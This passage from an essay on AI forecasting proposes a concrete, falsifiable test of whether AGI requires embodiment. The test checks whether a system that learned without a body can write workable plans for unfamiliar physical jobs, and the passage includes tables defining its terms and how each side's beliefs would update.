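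The panel's composition is another reason for caution, because it includes the kind of forecasters who underestimated AI progress the most in Todd's comparison. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. So 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early.

A narrower target avoids some of these difficulties. Lee contrasts the panel with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts an "automated coder", software that can do an AI laboratory's programming in place of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, expects this in 2028. The work happens entirely on computers, so no one can redefine it to require hands, though someone might still think that learning it requires a body.

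Clear criteria don't make forecasts accurate. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes. But once Lean's users had certified the proof, everyone could see that the forecast had been wrong and by how much.

### A version that could fail

Tan and Jaiswal write that "without embodiment, AGI cannot emerge as a capability of the system". Their argument about feasible plans suggests a version that could be tested:

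*By the end of 2028, no AI system that has learned without a body will write workable plans for unfamiliar physical jobs as often as the average adult does.*

This is a more concrete version of the reasoning test that the researcher imagined earlier, and both sides need to agree on what each phrase in it means.

| Phrase | Definition |
|---|---|
| Learned without a body | The training data include no robot recordings and no practice at steering a body or character through a real or simulated space. Text, images, sound, video, web browsing and programming tools are allowed |
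| Unfamiliar physical jobs | 100 jobs that the organisers keep secret, such as getting a sofa up a narrow staircase or packing a van |
| Workable plan | The organisers carry out the plan exactly as written, and the job gets done without damage |
| Average adult | Three randomly chosen adults plan each job from the same photographs and measurements as the system, and the organisers combine their results |
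| No eligible entry | If no developer enters a system whose training record an auditor can check, neither side wins |

Because the organisers do the lifting, the test measures whether the system knows what is feasible, not whether it has good motors. The people can't touch anything beforehand either, so they have only their past experience, which the system is supposed to lack. With 100 plans from the system and 300 from people, chance would typically shift the difference between their success rates by about six percentage points. Repeating a close result would be better than arguing over it.

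The rule about entries prevents an empty victory. Without it, supporters of the claim could win because no company had bothered to take part.

The two sides also have to agree beforehand what each will concede. If both accept the researcher's figures for her test, they can work out, before anyone writes a plan, how its result would change their beliefs.

| Belief that AGI needs a body | Before the test | If the system matches people | If it doesn't |
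|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 80% | 57% | 97% |
| Researcher | 40% | 18% | 82% |
| Opponent | 10% | 4% | 44% |

A supporter whose side lost would still think the claim slightly more likely than not, which is reasonable after one test of one ability, but he could no longer use feasible plans as a reason for believing it. An opponent whose side lost would have to take the claim seriously. He could blame the failure on poor data or too little computing power only if he had named that assumption and a way to check it before the test.

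The training record is the hardest condition to meet, because companies would have to open their data to an auditor. Once they all train their general models on robot recordings, nobody will be able to enter a strong system that learned without a body unless a company trains one specially.
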